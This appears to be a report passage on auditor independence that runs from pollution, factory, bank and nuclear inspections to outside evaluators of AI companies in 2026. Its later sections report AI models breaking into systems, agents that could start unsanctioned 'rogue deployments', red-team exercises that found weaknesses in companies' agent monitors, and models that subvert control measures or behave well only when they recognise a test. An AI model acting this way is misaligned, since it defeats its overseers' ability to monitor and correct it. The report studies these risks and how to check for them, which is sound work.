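Fifteen of the 34 audit firms active in the second year worked under both systems at once, so Duflo and colleagues could compare each firm's reports under the two systems. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the reformed system, and the pollution levels it reported were 0.13 standard deviations higher. The reforms therefore didn't work simply by attracting more honest or more competent firms. A comparison that also took account of the backcheck readings gave a similar result, but it used far fewer readings and was not statistically significant (p = 0.12).

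The researchers introduced the reforms as a package because they had too few plants to test each part separately, so the experiment can't show which part mattered most. The evidence about individual parts is weaker. Reported pollution jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when pay for accuracy began, after falling throughout the first year. But the researchers didn't randomise the timing, so another change at the start of the second year could have contributed. Tentative evidence also suggests that audit firms became more accurate at plants under the ordinary system after a backcheck at one of their clients.

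The higher fee probably wouldn't have worked on its own. It gave auditors about 21,000 rupees more per plant, but taking real readings would have cost an auditor who had been inventing them about 26,000 rupees more. Without backchecks, she could have kept the extra money and continued inventing readings. Backchecks would also have been weaker on their own, because plants could still have hired the most lenient auditor they could find.

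### Where the result might not apply

Gujarat adopted much of the package. 3ie (2019), which helped to fund the experiment, reports that in 2012 the regulator's leaders approved random assignment, a predetermined fee and rechecks by academic auditors, and that the changes took effect in January 2015. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* also reports that the new guidelines require random assignment.

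Other fields may gain less, because Gujarat's ordinary audits were so poor that they left plenty of room for improvement. Measuring the pollution from a chimney is also easier to repeat than judging whether a bank has valued its loans correctly, and a new auditor can learn to do it at a new plant within a day. The experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that backcheckers might eventually collude with auditors. The researchers tentatively estimate that the reforms cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300, but those figures depend on strong assumptions about the harm from pollution.

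### Which factory auditors report more

Evidence from other countries suggests that who pays the auditor matters, but is only one influence. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed 16,795 audits of working conditions at 5,819 factories in 66 countries. A single large auditing company carried them out between 2004 and 2009, mostly for clothing, electronics and toy brands. The paper compared audits of the same factory under different conditions. The average audit reported 6.5 violations.

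| Difference between audits | Change in reported violations |
|---|---|
| The factory or its agent paid, instead of the brand | 8% fewer |
| Someone on the team had audited the factory before | 4% fewer |
| The team was all women, instead of all men | 6% more |
| The team included men and women, instead of only men | 7% more |
| The best-trained member had taken seven more training courses | About one more violation |

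Teams with longer-serving auditors also reported more violations, though each extra year of service added less than the one before. Unannounced audits found slightly more violations than announced ones, but the difference could have been due to chance (p = 0.15).

This evidence is weaker than the evidence from Gujarat because the company did not assign the teams at random. It said it chose them mainly by language and availability, which makes bias less likely. No one backchecked the audits either, so a longer list of violations may come from a stricter auditor or a more accurate one.

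The effect of payment is also much smaller than that of Gujarat's reforms, possibly because the brands nearly always decided which factories to audit and who would pay. A factory that paid for its own audit therefore probably had little power to seek out a lenient auditor. If so, regulators should worry more about who chooses the auditor than about who pays.

### Inspecting the audit firms

The United States tried to improve financial audits while still letting companies choose their auditors. After the collapse of the energy company Enron, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects audits, decides which firms may audit listed companies, and can fine those firms. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission told Congress that companies should also have to change auditors periodically, but the act didn't require this.

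Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2015), in *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, examined whether investors trusted company accounts more once inspections began. Inspections reached companies at different times, depending on their auditor and financial year-end, so the researchers could separate the effect of inspections from general market trends. After inspections started, share prices responded more strongly to earnings news and trading volume around annual reports increased. This suggests investors found the accounts more credible. These results don't directly show that the accounts became more accurate, and inspectors still find serious faults in some of the audits they examine.

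Inspection results also seem to affect clients. *The Association between PCAOB Inspection Reports and Seasoned Equity Offering Discounting* studied listed companies that sold new shares. Among clients of smaller audit firms, which the board inspects every three years, companies sold their shares at a larger discount if their auditor had received a poor inspection report. This fits the idea that investors use the reports to judge how far to trust an audit, though it may also be that weaker companies hire weaker auditors.

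### The case for letting companies choose

Companies and audit firms can make a reasonable case for the usual arrangement. A well-known audit firm has many clients, and a scandal at one could drive the others away. Investors may sue if it misses a fraud. An auditor who returns every year also learns how the company works, whereas a newcomer may need months to learn enough to recognise anything unusual.

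Duflo and colleagues accept part of this argument. They suggest that assignments should last longer than a year where an auditor needs time to learn a client's books. They also note that reputation is a stronger incentive when a few large firms dominate the market, and that even in Gujarat, auditors with a reputation for accuracy seemed to charge more.

But a good reputation does little to win an auditor work if clients prefer a lenient one. According to an earlier draft of the Gujarat study, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2012), many of the auditors the regulator thought best had cut back or closed their audit business to concentrate on consulting. In financial auditing, EY had a global reputation to protect and had known Wirecard for about a decade, but still failed to notice that much of the company's cash was missing.

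In the factory audits, teams with more years of auditing experience reported more violations, but teams that had visited the same factory before reported slightly fewer. An outside body could keep most of the benefit of familiarity by assigning an auditor for a nonrenewable term of, say, five years. The auditor would have time to learn the business and no reason to seek reappointment by pleasing the client.

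### Who should pay for AI audits

AI developers mostly choose their own outside evaluators and negotiate the terms in private. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that audits could become a formality if auditors compete for developers' contracts. Even if the auditor's contract guarantees her the same fee whatever she finds, she may still expect to lose the next job if her report is harsh.

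Removing the fee would solve only part of the problem, because evaluators also depend on developers for access. METR took no payment for its investigation of the attack on Hugging Face, yet its staff said concern about future access had influenced some of their drafting. A charity or government could pay the evaluator instead, but the evaluator would still need the developer's agreement or a legal requirement to get access to an unreleased model.

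Brundage and colleagues list several other sources of funding. All have advantages over payment by the developer, but each could create a new problem:

| Who would pay | Why it might help | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Insurers | They lose money if they underestimate a risk | They may ignore harms that their policies exclude |
| A fund run by a regulator | Developers can't withhold the fee | Political pressure on the regulator could reach the auditor |
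| Businesses using AI in high-stakes work | A failure could hurt them directly | Each may leave the others to pay |
| A levy on the whole industry | No single developer controls the money | Developers may share an interest in lenient audits |

The paper gives particular attention to insurers and regulators but recommends none of these options, because there is little evidence on how well they work. It calls for urgent research and for progress towards an alternative by the end of 2026. Gujarat's central fund most resembles the regulator's fund. The Gujarat experiment is some of the best evidence available, but it tested the fund only together with random assignment and backchecks.

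Even with better funding, auditors would find it difficult to stay independent because there are so few leading developers. In other fields, rules often treat an auditor's independence as doubtful if one client provides more than 10 or 15 per cent of its fees. An AI auditor whose clients all paid the same amount would need at least seven clients to keep each below 15 per cent, and at least 11 to keep each below 10 per cent. A specialist firm might need to take on other kinds of work to find that many clients.

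Many of the people qualified to audit an AI developer also own shares in one. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly holding shares in the company they audit, and require other team members to disclose theirs. Former employees could contribute as specialists with a narrow role, since excluding them altogether might leave too few people who understand the technology.

### Auditing the AI auditors

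The same paper proposes an accreditation scheme with a basic certificate in AI systems, audit methods and ethics, and further qualifications in subjects such as biosecurity and information security. People without accreditation could still do technical work in a limited role, and extra training could bring in academic researchers. In December 2025, probably only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety assessments of the most advanced AI.

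Gujarat's auditors also had certificates, so accreditation alone would not guarantee honest reports. Brundage and colleagues therefore want policymakers to set up a nonprofit, modelled on the PCAOB, that would inspect auditors' work and withdraw accreditation from those who do it badly. It could also fine them or refer serious cases for enforcement. Governments would approve its standards, and much of its board would come from outside both the AI and auditing industries. Until such a body exists, the paper suggests that developers, charities, investors and insurers should pay for public assessments of audit quality.

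One suggested inspection method is to have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access, which would be a backcheck. The results would be harder to interpret than those in Gujarat. METR's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol showed that a result can depend almost entirely on how the tester counts cheating, so two honest auditors could disagree widely unless the oversight body fixed the scoring rules in advance. Without such rules, paying auditors to agree with the backcheck might encourage them to guess what the second auditor would say.

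Random assignment would also achieve less with so few auditors. If only three organisations can test a model for biological dangers, a developer can try to stay on good terms with all of them. Auditors usually have far less money than developers, so fear of lawsuits may lead some to refuse to examine the most dangerous systems, which could leave even fewer to choose from. Brundage and colleagues propose legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow established practice.

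Several of the paper's more than 40 listed authors work for organisations that evaluate AI models, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. These organisations could gain work if developers had to commission audits, which is a reason to examine the proposals carefully. However, the case against letting developers choose their auditors also rests on evidence from fields where the authors have no such interest.

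Some milder safeguards were already in place when the paper appeared. In December 2025, METR, Transluce, RAND and other organisations founded the AI Evaluator Forum, whose AEF-1 standard requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on a developer. Under the standard, payment should also not depend on the results. Developers that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI are expected to obtain independent outside evaluations if they can find qualified evaluators, but signing is voluntary, and Meta had not signed.

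Under these measures, developers can still choose their evaluators and keep some control over what those evaluators publish, as OpenAI and Anthropic did with METR's reviews in 2026.

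## Examiners with standing access to the firm

Even an honest auditor whom the client neither chose nor paid sees only what happens while she is there. In the payments example, suppose the finance director tells the manager to skip the review on five of the year's 250 working days. An auditor who visits on ten days chosen at random has about a 19 per cent chance of being there on at least one of those five. An examiner who works in the building all year is there for all of them. Even if she has only a one-in-five chance of noticing each skipped review, she has a 67 per cent chance of catching at least one.

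A resident examiner also learns what an ordinary week looks like, which helps her recognise an unusual one. Staff can behave well for a two-day visit, but few could keep that up for a year. She can return the next morning with another question, and a worried employee can find her without arranging a meeting. The drawback is that she spends her working days among the people she is supposed to judge. American banks and nuclear plants have had resident examiners for decades.

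### Resident examiners at banks

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises America's national banks, keeps teams of examiners at the largest ones all year. By law they may examine all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. They report to the OCC, which can order a bank to change its practices, fine it or remove its executives. The public rarely sees what they find, because the findings belong to the agency and the bank may not publish them without permission.

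To stop examiners from growing too close to a bank, the OCC generally reassigns the head of each team after five years. A 2004 law also bars senior examiners from taking a job at a bank they recently supervised until a year after they leave the agency.

These powers did not stop Wells Fargo's staff from opening up to 3.5 million accounts that customers may not have authorised, mostly to meet sales targets. In 2017 the OCC reviewed its own supervision of the bank and found that its examiners had known in January 2010 of about 700 whistleblower complaints, most of them about staff gaming the sales incentives. The head of the team asked the executive in charge of the branches about them. She said the bank encouraged staff to complain and investigated their complaints. The OCC found no record that examiners had checked her answer or made the bank look for the cause. The Los Angeles Times reported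 on the sales pressure in 2013, and the OCC did not fine the bank until 2016.

The examiners had access to the complaints, the staff and the accounts, but they relied on inquiry, which financial auditors may never rely on alone. Familiarity may have made them too ready to believe the executive, though they also had much other work after the financial crisis.

### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

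The Nuclear Regulatory Commission began stationing inspectors at power plants in 1978, and usually has at least two at each site. Its regulations require the plant to give them an office and "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees". Plant staff may not tell colleagues that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to, which prohibits the kind of warning that guards gave at the Upper Big Branch mine.

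The inspectors report to one of the commission's regional offices, which also sends specialists. Unlike bank examiners, the inspectors work for an agency that publishes most of its inspection reports. The commission has limited an inspector's stay at one plant to seven years.

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that leaking boric acid had eaten a hole about the size of a football through the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Only a stainless-steel lining less than half an inch thick still held back the pressure. Two years earlier, plant staff had photographed rust-coloured deposits on the lid and put the picture in an internal report. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's inspector general later found that the commission's resident staff had learned of the deposits but had not recognised their significance or told regional managers.

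The plant's owner, FirstEnergy, had also misled the commission about the condition of the lid. In 2006 it admitted that employees had made false statements and paid $28 million to avoid prosecution. The inspectors could have exposed those statements using a file they were entitled to read, but they needed someone who knew that boric acid corrodes steel to recognize the contradictory evidence in it.

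### Four AI companies in early 2026

The first attempt at something similar across several AI developers ran from 16 February to 16 March 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw chains of thought. They also gave it non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published that May, asked whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but not the means to make it hard to shut down. METR expected that to change substantially within months, and the attack on Hugging Face came in July.

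The companies had no right to approve the report, which was an improvement on earlier arrangements. But any of them could withdraw without METR saying so, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and then left. The companies could also remove non-public information about themselves, and METR mentioned a removal only where it judged the missing material highly relevant.

METR acknowledged what it had given up to keep good relations. It left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that had little bearing on its main conclusions, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. A customer or regulator needs those comparisons to know which developer keeps its promises. METR said the pilot was "not designed to provide robust accountability".

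### The promises of September 2026

After the Hugging Face attack, the heads of two companies promised outside evaluators much more access. In an essay of 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every leading AI company give an outside team "ongoing, employee-like access". These embedded evaluators would verify that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both the finished models and how the company trained them. Amodei cited bank supervisors as a precedent and committed Anthropic to providing this access whatever its competitors did. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge the same day, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

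The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which both companies signed that month, commits them to less. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the relevant pledge as one to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. Under that wording, a company could comply by letting an outsider test a finished model for two weeks.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, explains in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) why two weeks of testing would not be enough. The paper argues that testing the final version of a model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Many of the dangers also depend on things no test of a model can measure, such as whether the company's monitors cover every agent and how staff respond to an alarm.

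### Anthropic's terms

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving six METR staff access similar to an employee's. They have company equipment and desks, and can use internal tools on nearly the same terms as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team. Anthropic says it wants outsiders to understand its systems almost as well as it does, because it can't publish everything relevant to safety. It also gives more limited access to SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and Accenture, a consultancy.

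METR decides what it concludes and publishes. Anthropic cannot veto the result but can require METR to remove some sensitive material. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, cautions that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The experience of inspectors at Davis-Besse supports her point.

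The new terms did not cover everything METR did at Anthropic that autumn. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal version of the report, under an older agreement that let Anthropic veto publication, though Anthropic removed nothing. When METR (2026) summarised its tests of Claude Mythos 5.2 before the model's release, Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR approved it. METR published work on one company under three sets of terms in three weeks, so a reader needs to check the note on independence at the top of each report before deciding how far to trust it.

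### OpenAI's terms

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. Two of the projects concern reinforcement learning (training in which a model tries things and is rewarded for success) or its effects.

| Organisation | What it will examine | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert the measures meant to control them, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
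| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, including what the company's own monitors missed | METR sets its priorities within that run; the two have provisionally agreed on a second assessment, of monitoring |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |

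Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that the team's access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves each team member, can ask Transluce to remove non-public information, and decides on any request for further access. Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. It may not publish results about that model, but it could report a serious problem to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the unredacted findings.

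Transluce secured the right to publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, which could be useful evidence about the company. For example, if OpenAI gave Transluce every transcript except those from one week in July, readers would know to ask about that week.

The rules about talking to staff are stricter. OpenAI approves in advance which employees Apollo may speak to. If anyone else approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

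The second rule is reasonable enough, since an auditor shouldn't rely on an interview alone either. The first is harder to defend. An engineer who knows that a colleague skipped a safety test would have to tell her employer that she wanted to talk, and the law might not protect her if she did. A nuclear plant could not impose such a rule on a resident inspector.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work with outside assessors, said these assessors would have deep access to some of its most sensitive tools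 and models.

Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements because the assessors are credible and OpenAI admitted them voluntarily, but thought the agreements fell well short of Altman's promise. Mowshowitz also thought Goodfire's role looked more like contract work than outside scrutiny. The first phase consists of pilots, and Transluce says it intends to return in early 2027 with broader access.

### What the access has produced

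Outside access helped Anthropic uncover an incident before the outside group, METR, had read the relevant files. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in August, while staff were assembling transcripts to share with METR, they found a set that the company's July search for break-ins by its models had missed. The July search had found three break-ins, and the missed transcripts contained a fourth, from January, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

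Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged, and the search found no other cases as serious. No outsider has repeated it. Still, having to hand over a complete set of records exposed a gap that the company had missed when searching on its own.

Access also let outsiders attack safeguards they could not have tested from outside, and find weaknesses that the companies' descriptions of their monitoring would not have revealed. A METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems that monitor AI agents inside Anthropic, and discovered several new weaknesses. In October METR published the results of a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, carried out with an employee of Redwood Research. That exercise also exposed new weaknesses, according to METR's *Updates*.

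METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most ambitious report so far. It examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff to the work from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal figures on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

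METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). When METR included other developers' models in the calculation, the figure fell to 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the speed-up.

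### Had Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

The number two matters because Anthropic's safety framework contains a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) summarises it as two conditions. The company must observe or expect its models' abilities to improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and the cause must plausibly be AI rather than, say, more computing power. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company had revised the threshold that summer.

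Within three months, five accounts of where the company stood had appeared, one of them in private:

| Account | Had progress doubled? |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's public risk report, August | AI had sped up research considerably, though by less than a factor of 2 |
| The version METR read in private | The central estimate was just under 2 and more likely too high than too low, but it was plausible that the company exceeded 2 overall |
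| Anthropic's filing for its share sale, early November | The company "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| METR's review of the risk report, 5 November | It was plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed it |
| Ajeya Cotra, 6 November | The company appeared to have crossed it already |

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the risk report. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". The public sentence was not false, since it matched the company's central estimate, but it left out the company's doubts about a threshold that the estimate had almost reached. Only someone who had read both versions could have noticed the omission.

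METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low. METR and Anthropic disagreed about whether an early warning should have been triggered. That matters less than whether anyone was in danger, but the purpose of a threshold is to give early warning. Cotra works at METR but was not involved in the assessment, did not see the unredacted text and wrote in a personal capacity.

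The public can check little of this. METR says it could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to withhold confidential details that might help competitors move faster. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made cuts, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also warned that much of the withheld evidence had several plausible interpretations.

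Anthropic's reason is credible. Details of how a leading company trains its models are valuable to competitors, and publishing them could speed up the progress that worried METR. Bank examiners also keep their evidence secret, but the OCC can act on what they find. METR's only power is to tell people what it finds, and each redaction reduces that power.

### The case against embedded evaluators

A month before Anthropic published its terms, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check because it is too close to the company, has too few staff, and has only authority that Anthropic could take away. Gyges also found Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors so misleading that it looked like an attempt to avoid real oversight.

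METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre where some of those employees also have desks. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to decline the work under the independence rules for accountants.

The best reply to the charge that METR is too close to Anthropic is that it contradicts the company in public. In May it said that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and in November it questioned whether the company had missed its own threshold. According to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), METR is funded by donations and takes no fee, though AI companies give it free use of their models. But the published disagreements can't show how many others METR softened or dropped. It admitted to leaving some unflattering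 claims out of the Frontier Risk Report.

Money may solve part of the staffing problem. METR secured about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, but it would still have to hire from the same small pool of qualified people.

Gyges is right about authority. Anthropic invited METR in and could ask it to leave. That would embarrass a company that has made a public promise, but embarrassment is a weaker constraint than a law. Legal power is not enough either, since the OCC's examiners had it and still let 700 complaints drop. METR, which has no such power, published its disagreement with Anthropic about three months after the risk report appeared, and according to NPR its findings led some people in the field to call for new regulation.

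### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose AI Assurance Levels (AALs), a scale of how much confidence an AI audit can give.

| Level | What the auditor can do | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Reach conclusions mainly about a particular system, relying heavily on what the company provides | The best existing practice, and the recommended minimum for advanced AI |
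| AAL-2 | See more non-public information, take less on trust and assess risks across the company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Take still fewer of the company's claims for granted, across all its relevant systems and procedures | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

METR's stay at Anthropic had some features of AAL-2, since it combined internal data with interviews. But it concentrated on the speed of research and did not cover areas such as security or safeguards against misuse. Transluce's pilot, which covered a few models and a selection of OpenAI's tests, looks closer to AAL-1. Neither arrangement could reveal a determined deception, because in both the company controlled much of what the evaluators saw.

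Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to expire when the facts behind them change, with new reviews after a major release or a serious incident. This is a good argument for giving examiners standing access. METR's November review of the risk report covered the models Anthropic had in mid-July. By the time the review appeared, METR had tested Claude Mythos 5.2, which it considered substantially better than an earlier model, Fable 5.1, on tasks with checkable answers.

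### Access by law

The European Union has the strongest legal powers to inspect AI developers. Under its AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office can demand documents from companies that supply general-purpose models in the EU. If the documents aren't enough to establish whether a company is complying, or if the office wants to investigate a serious risk, it can evaluate the model and require access to it, including the source code. If a company refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

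Companies have had duties under this part of the act since August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. The act does not require the AI Office to announce its requests for documents, so outsiders may not know when it makes one. The act also does not provide for inspectors stationed at a company, so an official who wants to know whether a developer's staff read last night's alerts would have to ask in writing and wait for a reply.

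American state laws rely on reporting. California's SB 53, already in force, requires large developers to report serious incidents and to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. Each developer must also publish a safety framework describing how it uses outside assessors, but the law doesn't require it to let any in. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law doesn't place an inspector inside the company, so the attorney general would have to open an investigation and demand the records to test an allegation such as the Midas Project's against OpenAI.

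New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, so nobody has used its powers yet. It requires AI developers to publish frameworks and report incidents, and it sets up an office to oversee them within the Department of Financial Services, which supervises the state's banks. The department has long experience of sending examiners into firms, but the act does not provide for resident examiners at AI developers.

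The evaluators who saw the most inside AI companies in 2026 were there by invitation, while the regulators with legal powers had no permanent presence there. The EU AI Act offers one way to give such evaluators legal backing, because it lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. If the Commission appointed a group such as METR or Apollo, the developer could not end the evaluation by withdrawing consent.

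## Which methods suit AI developers' safety commitments, and what they cost

Even an evaluator with full access to an AI company, whether by invitation or by law, needs specific claims to check. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) thinks that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because companies' safety claims are too general and imprecise for anyone to confirm or refute.

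The objection applies mainly to claims about losing control of AI. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model would try to undermine human control. A good score on an alignment test may mean only that training taught the model to do well on such tests. No company's public claims cover all the important questions. Cotra would rather have outside investigators work like scientists, forming hypotheses about a danger, finding ways to test them and publishing as much of the evidence as they can. Readers could then judge the investigators too, and a company would gain less by choosing friendly ones.

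This objection is strong against auditing a claim such as "our model would not resist correction", but much weaker against auditing a promise about procedure, such as "we test every model before our staff use it". Auditors can check promises of the second kind now, because they don't need a mature science of AI risk to find out whether a test took place before staff used a model.

Many written commitments are vague. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) notes that OpenAI's first framework called its own risk thresholds "speculative". Anthropic's framework said the company "may also solicit external expert input" before its final decisions, which it could honor without consulting anyone. The paper recommends replacing such clauses with if-then commitments. For example, a developer could promise that if a model scores within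 ten points of the threshold for biological weapons, two outside biologists will read the results before release. An auditor could then ask for the score, the biologists' names and the date they finished reading.

Apollo Research has tried to make even the difficult claims more specific. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators set out to verify or falsify particular safety claims. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four that a developer should be able to make about whether its models subvert the measures meant to align and control them:

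1. Training did not reward subversion.
2. Strong tests found no tendency towards it.
3. No model attempted it while working inside the company.
4. The company would detect a model reasoning about it.

A single transcript could disprove the third claim, so it is much easier to test than a general assurance of safety. Proving it would require complete records and a reliable way to search them. The second claim depends on what counts as a strong test, so Cotra's objection still partly applies to it.

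### A design for compliance reviews

Homewood and colleagues distinguish compliance reviews, which assess whether a company follows its safety framework, from adequacy reviews, which judge whether following it would keep the risk low enough. A company could pass a compliance review while using tests that miss the danger. The paper covers only compliance reviews, which Anthropic and G42 had already committed to commissioning.

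The paper rates six kinds of possible reviewer. The four largest accounting firms score high on experience of compliance reviews and on handling secrets, but low on knowledge of advanced AI. Specialist evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research know AI well but have little experience of compliance reviews. Consultancies, law firms, security auditors and firms that audit everyday uses of AI all have gaps. The paper therefore favours teams, typically an accounting firm that hires an evaluator as a subcontractor. The ratings are the judgement of 14 researchers, at least one of whom worked at METR, which could win such business. They also rate the accounting firms highly for reputation, although one of the four, EY, failed to detect that cash was missing at Wirecard.

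Homewood and colleagues sort the evidence a reviewer could see into four layers. Structural evidence, such as organisation charts and board minutes, describes how the company intends to govern itself. Procedural evidence includes internal reports and approval emails. Operational evidence comes from interviews, staff messages and watching people work. Technical evidence comes from system logs, test results and the models themselves.

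A company can give a reviewer something specific to check by writing a list of controls for each commitment. The paper uses the example of keeping a safety case (a structured argument that a model is safe enough) accurate after release. Its sample controls include naming two people to monitor the safety case, reviewing the threats every quarter and holding a meeting after each release. The reviewer tests a random selection of the controls and marks each one as implemented or not. This makes the review more consistent, but staff can satisfy the meeting control without reading the safety case.

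The researchers combine these choices into three versions, which a company can mix:

| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Large accounting firm | Accounting firm and AI evaluator | Accounting firm and several kinds of specialist |
| Evidence | Structural | Structural and procedural, plus staff interviews | All four layers |
| Yardstick | The framework as written | A short list of controls | A detailed list of controls |
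| What the public learns | That a review took place | The overall result | A summary report |
| If the company fails | No delay to its plans | It delays some actions until it complies in a few key areas | It delays some actions until it complies in more key areas |
| Timing | When the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

The minimalist version would almost never expose paper compliance. The reviewer would read the documents that a company complying only on paper is most likely to have in order, at a time the company chose. The company could then announce that a large accounting firm had reviewed it. The paper acknowledges that structural evidence gives little assurance, but presents this version as a realistic first step. That step might do harm if customers took the announcement to mean that the reviewer had found no problems.

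The more ambitious version is the first to give the reviewer a reasonable chance of finding a skipped test, because the reviewer sees approval emails and talks to staff. Only the comprehensive version includes the system logs, which would show conclusively whether the test was run.

A yearly review also leaves long gaps at a company that releases several models a year. Homewood and colleagues consider linking reviews to events such as a major release, which would concentrate checks when risk is highest, but think this could burden companies with many models. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September 2026, recommends continuous assessment instead, with detailed reports at least every quarter and a clear route for raising urgent problems.

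### What outsiders can't replace

The Frontier Model Forum, AI developers' own industry body, sees a more limited role for outside assessment. Its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) says outside assessment can complement a company's internal safety work and governance but can't replace them, because internal teams know their systems best. According to the paper, outsiders can confirm the company's own work, test the model with different methods, and supply expertise the company lacks, for instance in biological weapons.

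The Forum is right that outsiders can't do the daily work. An evaluator who arrives after training can't monitor it, and a company without a competent safety team would have nothing worth auditing. But the need for an internal team doesn't justify accepting its account of what it did without checking it.

According to the report, reviewers of a company's written safety argument see the intended design, which may differ from what staff do under pressure. Repeating a test can reveal mistakes in the original, but it takes time and computing power, so assessors usually repeat only tests whose results are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold.

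The Forum also says assessors should receive only the minimum information they need. This suits a specialist the company hired to test one model. An auditor looking for paper compliance has to choose what to examine, and she can't do that if the company decides in advance what she needs.

### Matching promises to methods

The best way to check a commitment depends on what evidence a violation would leave. For each commitment, the table lists the check most likely to expose paper compliance and a way a determined company could still pass it.

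| Commitment | Most useful check | Access needed | How a hollow company could still pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test models before release | Re-run a sample of the tests on the released version | The model with and without its safeguards, the tasks and the scoring rules | The model recognises the test and behaves well for the company and the auditor alike |
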